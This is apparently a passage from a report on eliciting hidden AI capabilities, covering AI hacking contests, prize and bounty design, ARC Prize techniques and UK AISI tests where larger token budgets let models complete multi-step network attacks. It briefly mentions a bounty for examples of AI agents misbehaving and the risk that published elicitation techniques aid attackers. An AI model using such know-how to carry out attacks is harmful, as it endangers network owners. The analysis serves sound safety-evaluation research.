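Hack The Box ran a bigger contest for agents, Neurogrid, in November 2025. It attracted 156 AI teams, about 20 times as many as AI vs. Humans, and offered $50,000 in AI credits. CAI won with 41 of 45 flags. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Cybersecurity AI* that this style of contest had become "a solved game" for well-engineered agents. They work for Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI, and the results don't fully support their conclusion. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*,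 the best human team completed all 36 challenges and the best AI team completed 32. There were three challenges that no AI team completed, even though people were allowed to supervise the agents.

In *Neurogrid CTF*, one entrant's diary, 0ca (2025) describes finishing fifth with a home-made harness and a succession of models and tools. A free model solved eight challenges, stronger models in the same harness solved ten more, and three commercial coding tools then solved another twelve between them. The later tools faced harder challenges, so these numbers can't be used to rank them, but nearly all the progress came from switching to better products. Lack of money held 0ca back. OpenAI's Codex, which solved two of the hard challenges, wasn't tried until the last day, and 0ca would run every tool in parallel from the start next time. A prize paid after the contest doesn't help entrants buy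 computing power during it.

CAI's history suggests that a series of contests can prompt new development even if a single small one does not. At two events in the autumn of 2025, its developers noticed that their agent needed to work for longer. They improved how it recovered from errors and saved its progress, then ran it for 43 hours at Neurogrid. They also changed the models it used, so its win there doesn't show how much the new engineering helped.

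By 2026 easier contests had the same problem as AI vs. Humans, on a larger scale. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 16 teams solved every challenge at BSidesSF, a contest with a first prize of $1,500; the year before, only one team had come close. Speed again broke the ties, and teams gained speed by running more agents on better hardware. Include Security's own player solved almost everything with Claude Code, a one-line prompt and a subscription costing $100 a month. The winners ran several models at once under a coordinating model that passed useful discoveries between them. Their technique may be good, but with 16 perfect scores, the contest could only show that it was fast.

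Contest rankings are also becoming less useful for comparing agents with humans, because an agent's rank doesn't show how it compares with unaided people when its rivals use AI too. A contest organiser writing at sylvie.fyi says many players believe nobody could place well in one 2026 qualifier without AI help. At another Hack The Box event that year, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026).

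Testers can benefit from fresh challenges even without a special track for agents. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), researchers ran four autonomous agents themselves on the challenges from a live human contest.

### What $7,500 paid for

CAI's developers received $750 for 500 hours of work, or $1.50 an hour. At an assumed but reasonable rate of $100 an hour, that work cost $50,000. The prize can't have paid for the harness, which the company had built for its own purposes. At most it covered the small extra cost of entering. The contest was cheap because others had already funded the work it depended on.

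A simple calculation shows how much new work a prize could pay for. A team that has a chance *p* of winning a prize *V*, and whose time costs *w* an hour, breaks even at

hours = *p* × *V* / *w*

An entrant who has a one-in-five chance of winning $750 and values their time at $100 an hour can justify an hour and a half of work. At the same odds and hourly rate, the prize would have to be $250,000 to make 500 hours of new work worthwhile.

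People also enter contests for reasons besides money. Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *AI Safety Bounties* proposes paying the public to find dangerous capabilities that professional testers have missed. It cites surveys in which bug hunters rated learning new skills above money, but still suggests prizes of up to $1 million. It estimates that a well-resourced trial would take about $500,000 and four months of staff time.

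Petrov and Volkov point out that organisers hold hundreds of hacking contests every year, and argue that AI tracks might need little or no continuing funding once they became popular. That may be right for hacking, because plenty of hobbyists and companies already have an agent ready to enter. Tests of whether AI can help with biological weapons have no such pool of entrants, so a sponsor would have to pay for developing the agents.

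The only similar competition that Petrov and Volkov knew of was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran from 2023 to 2025. Its $29.5 million in prizes was nearly 4,000 times Palisade's pool. Teams built autonomous systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software. *SoK* (2026), a study of the systems and their results, credits the teams with technical advances. DARPA aimed to improve defence rather than measure existing models, but the contest is some evidence that large prizes can draw out new work.

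### The UK bounty

In late 2024, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, ran a bounty for new tests of what agents can do on their own, such as whether one could copy itself across the internet. It also asked for harnesses that made agents better at planning, coding and carrying out tasks. The institute offered to buy or license these so that its testers would not underestimate a model.

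Applicants first submitted a design or proposal, and the institute extended the deadline to 14 December after more interest than it had expected. Those it selected then had until 15 March 2025, at the latest, to build what they had proposed, with feedback from staff. Builders of tests received £2,000 for computing power at this stage, but got the main payment only if the finished test met the institute's criteria. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, usually £3,000 to £15,000 per test, and set separate terms for harnesses.

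Every harness had to run in Inspect, the institute's software for testing models, which let the institute try the harness on its own tasks and on later models. Some of the money may have gone to known methods, since the institute also published a list of existing harnesses it wanted people to adapt.

The institute does not appear to have published any results, so it's unclear how many harnesses it bought, what it paid for them, or whether any beat its own. The only visible activity around the bounty is a London event, Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations* research sprint, which offered £3,400 in prizes. The institute may have good reasons for keeping a powerful harness private, but outsiders can't judge whether paying for harnesses through a bounty works.

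### Paying by score, by hour or by technique

Payment by score is easy to administer and hard to dispute. Rethink Priorities heard from organisers of other AI prizes that precise criteria attract more talented people than subjective ones, because entrants can tell in advance what will win. But entrants bear all the risk, so they have reason to submit what they already have, spend more on computing power, and avoid ideas that will probably fail, which may include the techniques a sponsor most wants to find. The sponsor also doesn't learn how an entrant achieved a score unless the rules require an explanation.

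Payment by the hour moves the risk to the sponsor and lets people without savings or an employer behind them afford to do new work, but it also rewards slow work. At the UK rates for tests, Imperturbable's 17 hours would have earned £1,700 to £3,400 and CAI's 500 hours £50,000 to £100,000, though their agents solved the same 19 challenges. The UK institute limited this problem by approving proposals first and withholding the main payment until the work met its criteria. Those safeguards return some of the risk to the builder, and an approval stage may screen out strange ideas that would have worked.

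A sponsor that pays for the technique itself can reuse it. The sponsor can also run the harness on other tasks and models to test whether the technique carries over, which a contest score alone doesn't allow. But techniques are hard to price. A one-line change to a prompt may raise a score more than months of engineering, and its inventor can hardly let the sponsor inspect it before they agree on a price.

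Judging open-ended submissions also takes a lot of work. Palisade later paid for examples of AI agents misbehaving and received 295 entries. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine won awards. OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest drew 1,500 entries and gave 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries had taught OpenAI anything valuable, and mainly blamed mistakes in how the company had set up the contest.

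Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR AI, suggested to Rethink Priorities that bounty hunters first describe what they think they can show. The organiser would then name a price for a successful demonstration, and the hunter could decide whether the work was worth doing. The organiser would still pay only for success, but could offer more for an unusual idea.

A score prize would be most informative about elicitation if it paid for the margin over the sponsor's own best result, using the same model and challenges nobody had seen. Under that rule, Palisade would have owed nothing for the first contest, where its own agent tied, and a good deal for the second. The sponsor would also have to make a serious attempt of its own before asking for help.

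### Spreading the techniques

If an open contest finds a better technique, people who want to misuse the model may learn it too. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at the group that became METR, raised this worry with Rethink Priorities in 2023. Entrants do share their methods. 0ca published complete records of the Neurogrid attempts, and the winners at BSidesSF released their agent publicly. Some contests, including the ARC Prize, require entrants to publish their methods to win.

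Alex Rice, chief technology officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, replied that well-resourced people with bad intentions will search anyway. A bounty then raises the chance that someone well-meaning finds the technique first. This argument works well for ordinary software, because the owner can usually fix a flaw once someone reports it. AI developers often can't fix a model so easily. They can add safeguards or cut off access if they host the model themselves, but they can't recall the copies once they have released its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

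Rice's reply is also weaker for original techniques, which attackers might not have found for years. But advice like Imperturbable's, to read the task carefully and not guess, gives attackers almost nothing new. The objection is therefore weak against Palisade's contests, but much stronger against a bounty that finds a regime change.

One precaution is to delay publication. The *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, a $100,000 contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan in late 2025 on how much AI agents help human hackers, required entrants to keep their solutions private until 30 days after it ended. (Gray Swan also runs contests for defeating a model's safeguards, but these measure how well a model refuses, not how much it can do. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a $300,000 example.) A month's delay helps only if the developer can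 use the time to strengthen its safeguards. Rethink Priorities prefers that organisers publish by default and withhold only what they judge dangerous, because a developer with full control over submissions could hide embarrassing ones.

Sponsors can also restrict entry. Rethink Priorities describes a scheme in which about 20 vetted people sign confidentiality agreements and spend a week testing a developer's internal models on site, at a cost of roughly $260,000. Such a scheme could test a model before its release, whereas an open contest would have to give the public access to it. But it would miss capable people the sponsor doesn't know about. None of the nine startups that Palisade approached took part, and three of the five outside entrants on its list, including the winner, entered without an invitation. A sponsor could find such people by holding an open contest on models already on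 sale, then hiring the best entrants to test an unreleased one. Gray Swan similarly considers its top performers for confidential work with AI developers.

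## What the ARC Prize contests discovered

The ARC Prize is a series of contests in solving abstract visual puzzles. Contests on these puzzles began in 2020 and have offered more than $4 million in total. They are the longest-running test of whether open prizes lead to new techniques. Entrants turned a little-known method, training a model afresh on each puzzle, into a standard approach. AI companies produced the largest advance of the period, models trained to reason at length, and contest entrants were building on it by 2026.

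### The puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the puzzles to test whether a system can pick up a rule it has never met. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, but an invented puzzle with three cells is enough to show the idea:

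| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue, black, black | black, black, blue |
| Example 2 | red, red, black | black, red, red |
| Example 3 | yellow, black, yellow | black, yellow, yellow |
| Test | black, green, black | ? |

The first two examples fit either mirroring the row or pushing every coloured cell to the right. Mirroring would leave the third row unchanged, so the rule must be to push, and the answer is black, black, green. Solvers get two attempts at each test grid because some puzzles are ambiguous, as *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains.

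The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. The organisers released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and a set of games, ARC-AGI-3, a year later. Their paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the history up to 2025. The 2026 team counts and the winning ARC-AGI-2 score come from the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

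| Contest | Test | Prizes offered | Teams | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | $20,000 | 913 | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Over $1 million | 1,430 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | $1 million | 1,455 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | $700,000 | 3,543 | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Part of a $2 million total | 4,923 | 72.56% |

Two smaller contests in 2022 and 2023 offered $100,000 each.

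The organisers often paid out much less than they offered. In 2025 they set aside $700,000 for a score of 85%, which nobody reached. The winners, two NVIDIA researchers competing as NVARC, received $25,000. But the contest drew effort that the organisers didn't pay for. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), seven well-funded startups told the organisers that they had shifted their priorities to the puzzles, and several large laboratories had started work on them too.

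### Rules that shape the search

According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), each entry in the 2025 contest had 12 hours to solve 240 unseen puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle, on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors with no internet connection. Running offline keeps the hidden puzzles from leaking, but it also rules out every commercial model available only online. Entrants may train their own models beforehand for as long as they can afford. The organisers pay partly for techniques and not just for rank, since winners have to publish their code and a separate prize for papers rewards new ideas regardless of score.

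The ARC Prize fixes the hardware and lets entrants choose the model, whereas a developer looking for hidden capabilities would fix the model and let people spend freely on getting more out of it. A new ARC Prize record may therefore come from a better open model rather than a better technique. The puzzles also have exact answers that a computer can check instantly, which is true of hacking puzzles but not of most help with biological weapons. Publishing a way to solve colour puzzles is harmless, but publishing a way to draw out dangerous capabilities may not be. The contests are still good evidence about the search for techniques, such as how long a new one takes to appear and whether it works beyond the puzzles it was made for.

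### Sampling many programs

The 2020 winner solved puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. Most entrants worked this way for the next three years, and scores rose slowly.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write the candidate programs instead. The model wrote many short Python programs for each puzzle, and Greenblatt ran them all on the examples and kept those that got every example right. This approach scored 50%, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026).

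The method works because a model that is usually wrong may still be right occasionally. As with independent teams, if each program has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 63% for 100 programs and over 99% for 500. The examples then make the correct one easy to find, though a program can reproduce all of them and still fail on the test grid. In the invented puzzle, a program that mirrors the row would have passed if the third example had been missing. The method uses computing power on hundreds of failed programs, and no number of samples will help if the model has no chance of writing the right one.

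Greenblatt's 50% is far above the 20% reached in 2020, but it was scored on the public puzzles, and both the model and the method had changed, so the ceiling test is inconclusive. The technique does well on the other two tests. Entrants were still using a version of it in 2026, with different models and on ARC-AGI-2, and they can raise their scores by drawing more samples. It is probably a regime change for tasks where answers can be checked quickly and reliably. For other tasks, the tester would have hundreds of candidate answers and no way to pick the right one.

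### Training on each puzzle

The winning method of 2024, test-time training, changes the model's weights during the contest run. The solver hides one of a puzzle's examples and trains the model to predict it from the others. In the invented puzzle, it might train the model to predict the yellow row from the blue and red ones, then the blue row from the yellow and red ones. It makes more training examples by swapping colours or rotating the grids. After this short training, the model answers the real test grid.

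*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how a team called the ARChitects used this to reach 53.5%. Their system also generated several candidate answers and ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each one when the puzzle was rotated or mirrored, because an answer that looks right in only one orientation is probably wrong.

The contest popularised the method but did not produce it. *ARC Prize 2024* credits the method to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, whom the organisers had first seen using it in 2023. The breakthrough therefore came more than three years after the first contest, though it may have required better language models. A developer with a few weeks before release can't count on finding something similar.

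Test-time training scored well above brute-force search, although here too the underlying models had improved. It also worked on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03% using a small model of four billion parameters. The computing cost was $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, applied the method to an image model instead of a language model and scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. But all these results come from one family of puzzles, each of which comes with solved examples. To use the method on a hacking task, a tester would need solved examples of the same task, and would seldom have them.

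Gains from further work shrank quickly. Nguyen and Trinh started from NVARC's released model, which averaged 28.96% on one of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 sets. They built a corpus of 12,000 puzzle rules and generated nearly 96,000 practice puzzles from it, but training on these did no better than training on 1,920 real ones. With the real puzzles and a better schedule for the four processors, they raised the average by about four points, to 33.06%. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, combined NVARC's system with a program search that uses very little compute and no neural network, and reached 31.53%.

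A curve fitted to these results would have predicted a ceiling in the thirties, but the winner of the same contest scored 91.25%. Much of that difference must come from newer and stronger open models, so it isn't purely the result of a missed technique, but the forecast would have been just as wrong. Test-time training changed the trend in scores on these puzzles when it arrived, and within two years its own gains had levelled off.

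### Revising an answer in a loop

ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". Unlike plain sampling, a refinement loop uses the errors from each attempt to guide the next. In the invented puzzle, the model might first write a program that mirrors the row. The program fails on the third example when the software runs it, and the software returns the wrong output next to the right one. This gives the model a good hint that cells move instead of swapping sides. Some loops keep several promising attempts and have the model combine or alter them.

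Jeremy Berman ran a loop of this kind with Grok-4, a commercial model from xAI, and had it revise plain-English instructions instead of Python programs. The loop scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Eric Pang's loop improved programs and reused ideas from earlier puzzles. It scored 77.1% and 26.0%, at about $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. It is hard to tell from these scores how much the loops added, because Grok-4 was also much stronger than the models behind earlier records.

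A fairer comparison comes from the end of the year. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the organisers' analysis, reports that the best model without a loop scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% inside a loop built by the startup Poetiq. Gemini could have scored at most 37.6% without the loop, so the loop added at least 16 points. Poetiq later reported 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, without adjusting for the new model, according to The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization*.

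Loops therefore pass the ceiling test fairly clearly and carry over between models. Whether Poetiq's version carries over to other tasks is less certain, and one observer objected at the time that the approach was specific to these puzzles. The general method of trying something, checking it and trying again was not specific to them, because Naptime had used it to find memory errors in 2024. The scores don't show whether spending another dollar on revision improves results more than spending it on fresh samples. Loops look like an important extension of sampling, but calling them a separate regime change would require that comparison.

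### The laboratories' route

On 20 December 2024, two weeks after announcing the winners of that year's contest, ARC Prize reported a "breakthrough high score" by o3, a new OpenAI model. OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before answering. Contest entrants had been looking for better ways to use the models they had. Training a better model, as OpenAI did, is not elicitation under the definition used here, and a search limited to a finished GPT-4o would not have found the improvement.

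The rules did not forbid entrants from taking the same route, because training before the run is unlimited. Parts of the idea were also public. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that asking a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique and later became part of models such as o1, the predecessor of o3. Researchers had also shown how to train a model on its own correct solutions. SOAR, an entry for the 2025 paper prize, did this on a small scale by fine-tuning a program-writing model on records of its own searches. It reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 and won second place and $20,000, according to ARC Prize.

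Entrants could have found a small version of the laboratories' method, and one team did, but they could not have afforded to use it at the scale that mattered. Training a reasoning model from an ordinary one takes far more computing power than a $25,000 prize could justify, and in 2024 there was no strong open reasoning model to start from. The twelve-hour limit would also have held them back. Nguyen and Trinh cite the organisers' measurements of Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model from 2026, without that limit. It scored 22.8% when set to think briefly and 42.4% when set to think at length, at a cost of $0.45 per puzzle, more than twice that of NVARC's winning run.

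Once strong open reasoning models existed, contest entries caught up quickly. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was scoring over 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Entries for that year's contest closed at the start of November. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI offline, and three other teams also passed 85%. Chen's prizes totaled $442,500.

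Many 2026 entrants had to work out how to fit a reasoning model into the contest's limits. Nguyen and Trinh documented their work unusually well, with 189 runs on hidden puzzles. The four processors could produce about 62,000 tokens per test grid with Qwen3.8-27B, enough for one long attempt but not two. Their first version scored 26.81%. They then gave every grid a long first attempt before starting second ones, enforced the thinking limit more reliably, and had the model follow each answer with a Python program that they checked against the examples. They also fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions. The score rose to 44.03%, with most of the gain coming from how they ran the model, not the fine-tuning.

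The 17-point gain mostly recovered what the time limit had taken away, since the same model had already scored 42.4% without the limit. It therefore counts as a local improvement rather than a discovery. Nguyen and Trinh scored higher, 56.67%, with a much larger model. Processor memory had limited how many attempts the model could work on at once, so they deleted parts of the model to free memory. Such methods matter if the likely attacker has cheap hardware, but they don't increase what an attacker who can rent more hardware could achieve.

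### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games in which the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. Scoring depends on the number of moves, with internal reasoning free. For each level the score is

(human moves ÷ AI moves)²

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If the human needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. At the launch in March 2026, every leading model the organisers tested scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

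That article also describes a test with Duke University in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played through a harness hand-made for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained its builders' understanding of the first game, so the high score was not evidence that the model could work out a new one.

The contest was a more demanding test because its final games stayed hidden. It also paid $37,500 in June, halfway through, for the best published solutions. Tufa Labs won first place with the Duck, in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compared the Duck with a new harness that turns the raw grid into objects and their positions. With the same model and hardware, the new harness scored 16.53%, which was 13.7 times the Duck's score, so the Duck therefore scored about 1.2%.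 *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs had reached 72.56% by November. Publishing solutions midway may have helped everyone move faster, but model choice and effort also changed over those months, so the prize's effect is hard to isolate.

The comparison between harnesses holds the model fixed, so it is closer to a search for hidden capability than most of the contest's results are. The 13.7-fold gain on unseen games suggests that a poor view of the board had kept the model from showing much of what it could do. But the two scores don't show where the Duck's curve would have levelled off, so the ceiling test is unresolved.

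Outside the contest, people tried to raise the scores of commercial models. On the 25 public games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% in the organisers' harness, and *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for the same model in a harness from NVIDIA. In NVIDIA's harness, the model writes a small program that predicts what each move will do and corrects it whenever a prediction fails. Once the program seems reliable, the model uses it to plan moves before playing them. GPT-5.5, an older model, reached 50.2% with a version of the method. The gain is large and carries over between models, but the harness's developers could practise on these 25 games, and the Duke result shows how much that can matter.

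Part of the gap arose simply because the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on two features available to any paying customer, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with the model's official 7.8%, but the fairer baseline is probably the 13.3% from the public games, which matches the "tripled" in OpenAI's title.

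The organisers now test models both ways. For GPT-6 Astra, released later in the year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results at four levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
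| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the standard harness, each step up in effort added fewer points than the last (16, then 4.5, then 3.4). A tester could easily have concluded that the model was nearing its limit at a score between 60% and 70%. Keeping the reasoning raised the score to almost 100% for less money. The result passes the ceiling test, and it also holds for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which according to Faisal scored 49.8% without the reasoning kept and 97.5% with it. Returns can't be measured when scores are this close to the maximum. Even so, the gain came from repairing a defect, much like showing an agent its full history on InterCode-CTF, and didn't require a new way of using the model.

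GPT-6 Astra also turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and planned with them. Two months earlier, NVIDIA's external harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol do something similar. It is unknown whether OpenAI borrowed the idea, but the organisers expect good techniques from outside harnesses to end up inside models. If they are right, a technique that outsiders find for today's model is also an early sign of what the next model will do unaided.

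Chollet considers general settings fair, but not harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. That rule is sensible for measuring general intelligence, but a test for dangerous capabilities needs a looser one, because an attacker who wants to break into one kind of system will build a harness just for that purpose.

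## What larger token budgets revealed in UK tests

Besides changing the method, as in most of the cases so far, testers can get more out of a model by letting it work for longer. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised its token budget for hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million or more and changed little else. Models completed longer and harder attacks, and most were still improving when the tokens ran out. On medical questions the extra tokens made almost no difference.

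### Hacking tasks and simulated networks

AISI ran the first of these tests with Irregular, an AI security company. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore raises the success rate about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but takes ten times as many extra tokens.

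A model can't take in 50 million tokens at once, so AISI's otherwise plain harness used compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary. AISI counted successes cumulatively, so an attempt that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 10 million and a success at 50 million. This keeps the model, prompt and harness the same at every budget, but it may exaggerate the gain from larger budgets. METR (2026) points out that an agent may work differently if it knows how many tokens it can use. An agent with only 10 million tokens might use them better than one that expects 50 million. It is unclear how much this matters in practice.

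AISI also has two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. In one of them, The Last Ones, a model must complete a 32-step attack to take full control of a company's network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau.

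The 59% appears to be a relative gain. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 steps with 100 million, a gain of about six, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Eighteen months of new models had added about eight steps at the smaller budget, where GPT-4o averaged 1.7. But anyone who can pay can raise a token budget without technical skill, whereas an attacker can't speed up the arrival of the next model.

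In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10. Real companies should be harder to attack, because AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed AISI's data and found that two of five models had plateaued on The Last Ones by 100 million tokens. They count a model as having plateaued if, at the end of the test, its score is rising by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. The two were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the later version of Mythos Preview, which was already completing most of the steps. On the separate hacking tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

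### A time horizon of 2 hours or 14

METR measures time horizons at a 50% success rate, but AISI more often uses the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Testers first time human experts on each task, or ask them to estimate how long it would take. They then fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each length. METR uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

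p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which p(*t*) is 0.8. If *k* is 1, this is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so AISI's figures look shorter than METR's for an equally able model. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

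AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the 80% time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Progress also looks faster at the larger budget. The trend among models from the past year is about 60% steeper, enough to shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

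The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the longest task took a human expert 12 hours and that only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the low limit for its regular trend partly because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. A large budget clearly adds hours to the horizon, but these tasks can't measure precisely how many.

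### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI looked at 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found the cheapest successful run by any model on each one. The number of tokens in that run rose with the time a skilled human would need. The relationship is a power law:

tokens(*t*) = tokens(1 hour) × *t*ᵇ

where *t* is in hours and the exponent *b* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If *b* is 1, a task that takes a human twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If *b* is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

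If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task needs between about 16 million (2 million × 20⁰·⁷) and 40 million (2 million × 20). AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. This result fits the formula but is weak evidence for it, because the predicted range depends on the starting figure and the estimate of human time. If a one-hour task needed 1 million tokens, the range would be 8 to 20 million. With the original starting figure and AISI's earlier estimate of 14 hours, it would be 13 to 28 million.

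AISI also gives a looser rule of thumb, that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. This is hard to reconcile with its own exponent, which implies that if a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, a 40-hour working week should take at most 80 million. Very long tasks may need more than the formula predicts. On MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks, though fewer might have been enough.

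Longer tasks use more tokens, so a fixed budget hides a model's ability on the longest tasks first. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from a model doing better on the same task because it uses more tokens. AISI's rising curves include both effects, since a larger budget lets a model finish tasks that were too long before and gives it time to recover from mistakes on shorter ones.

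The horizon figures suggest that tokens were only part of what held the models back. If the token limit had been the only obstacle, multiplying it by 20 should have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold, and about 70-fold with an exponent of 0.7. It actually rose about sevenfold. (The comparison is rough, because the power law describes the cheapest successes and the horizon requires success 80% of the time.)

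Work in other fields also suggests that reliability is a limit. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found exponents mostly below 1 on mathematical programming problems, but the models' success rates fell to 50% on problems that take fast human solvers only a few hours. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of everyday computer use, agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, yet 44% of the tasks that people found easy were hard for agents. How long a task takes people seems to predict an agent's effort better than its success.

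### Where extra tokens stopped helping

On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the scores of all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that more computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work. A hacking agent can try an exploit and see whether it works, while a model that gives medical advice has no patient to test it on.

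Every HealthBench run without feedback stopped because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and none used up its 10 million tokens. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks done through a command line, about a third of the no-feedback runs used the whole budget. The flat HealthBench curve therefore shows that a larger budget didn't help the models in this set-up, but not what 10 million tokens of productive work would have achieved.

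McFadyen and colleagues also tested the effect of feedback directly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't. Feedback made no significant difference on HealthBench, even though the models were given the number of points each answer had earned, so poor feedback can't fully explain that result. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, the automatic grader may not have given better answers higher scores, or the harness may have been poorly suited to the task.

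Splitting the budget between ten fresh attempts and counting the best gave a different result from longer attempts. It raised the pass rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench. These scores apply only if somebody can tell which attempt is best. A patient usually can't tell, but an attacker sees which attack gets in. AISI likewise told its models when they had succeeded, which is realistic for much of hacking.

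### The dispute over plateaus

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that, in every half-year of model releases examined, scores levelled off as token use rose. The work came from a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, but does not necessarily represent MIRI's view. The team has proposed international limits on the computing power used in training, which would be much less useful if developers could make up for smaller training runs by letting models work for longer.

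Most of the disagreement with AISI disappears once the measurements are side by side:

| | AISI | Ruiloba Portilla |
|---|---|---|
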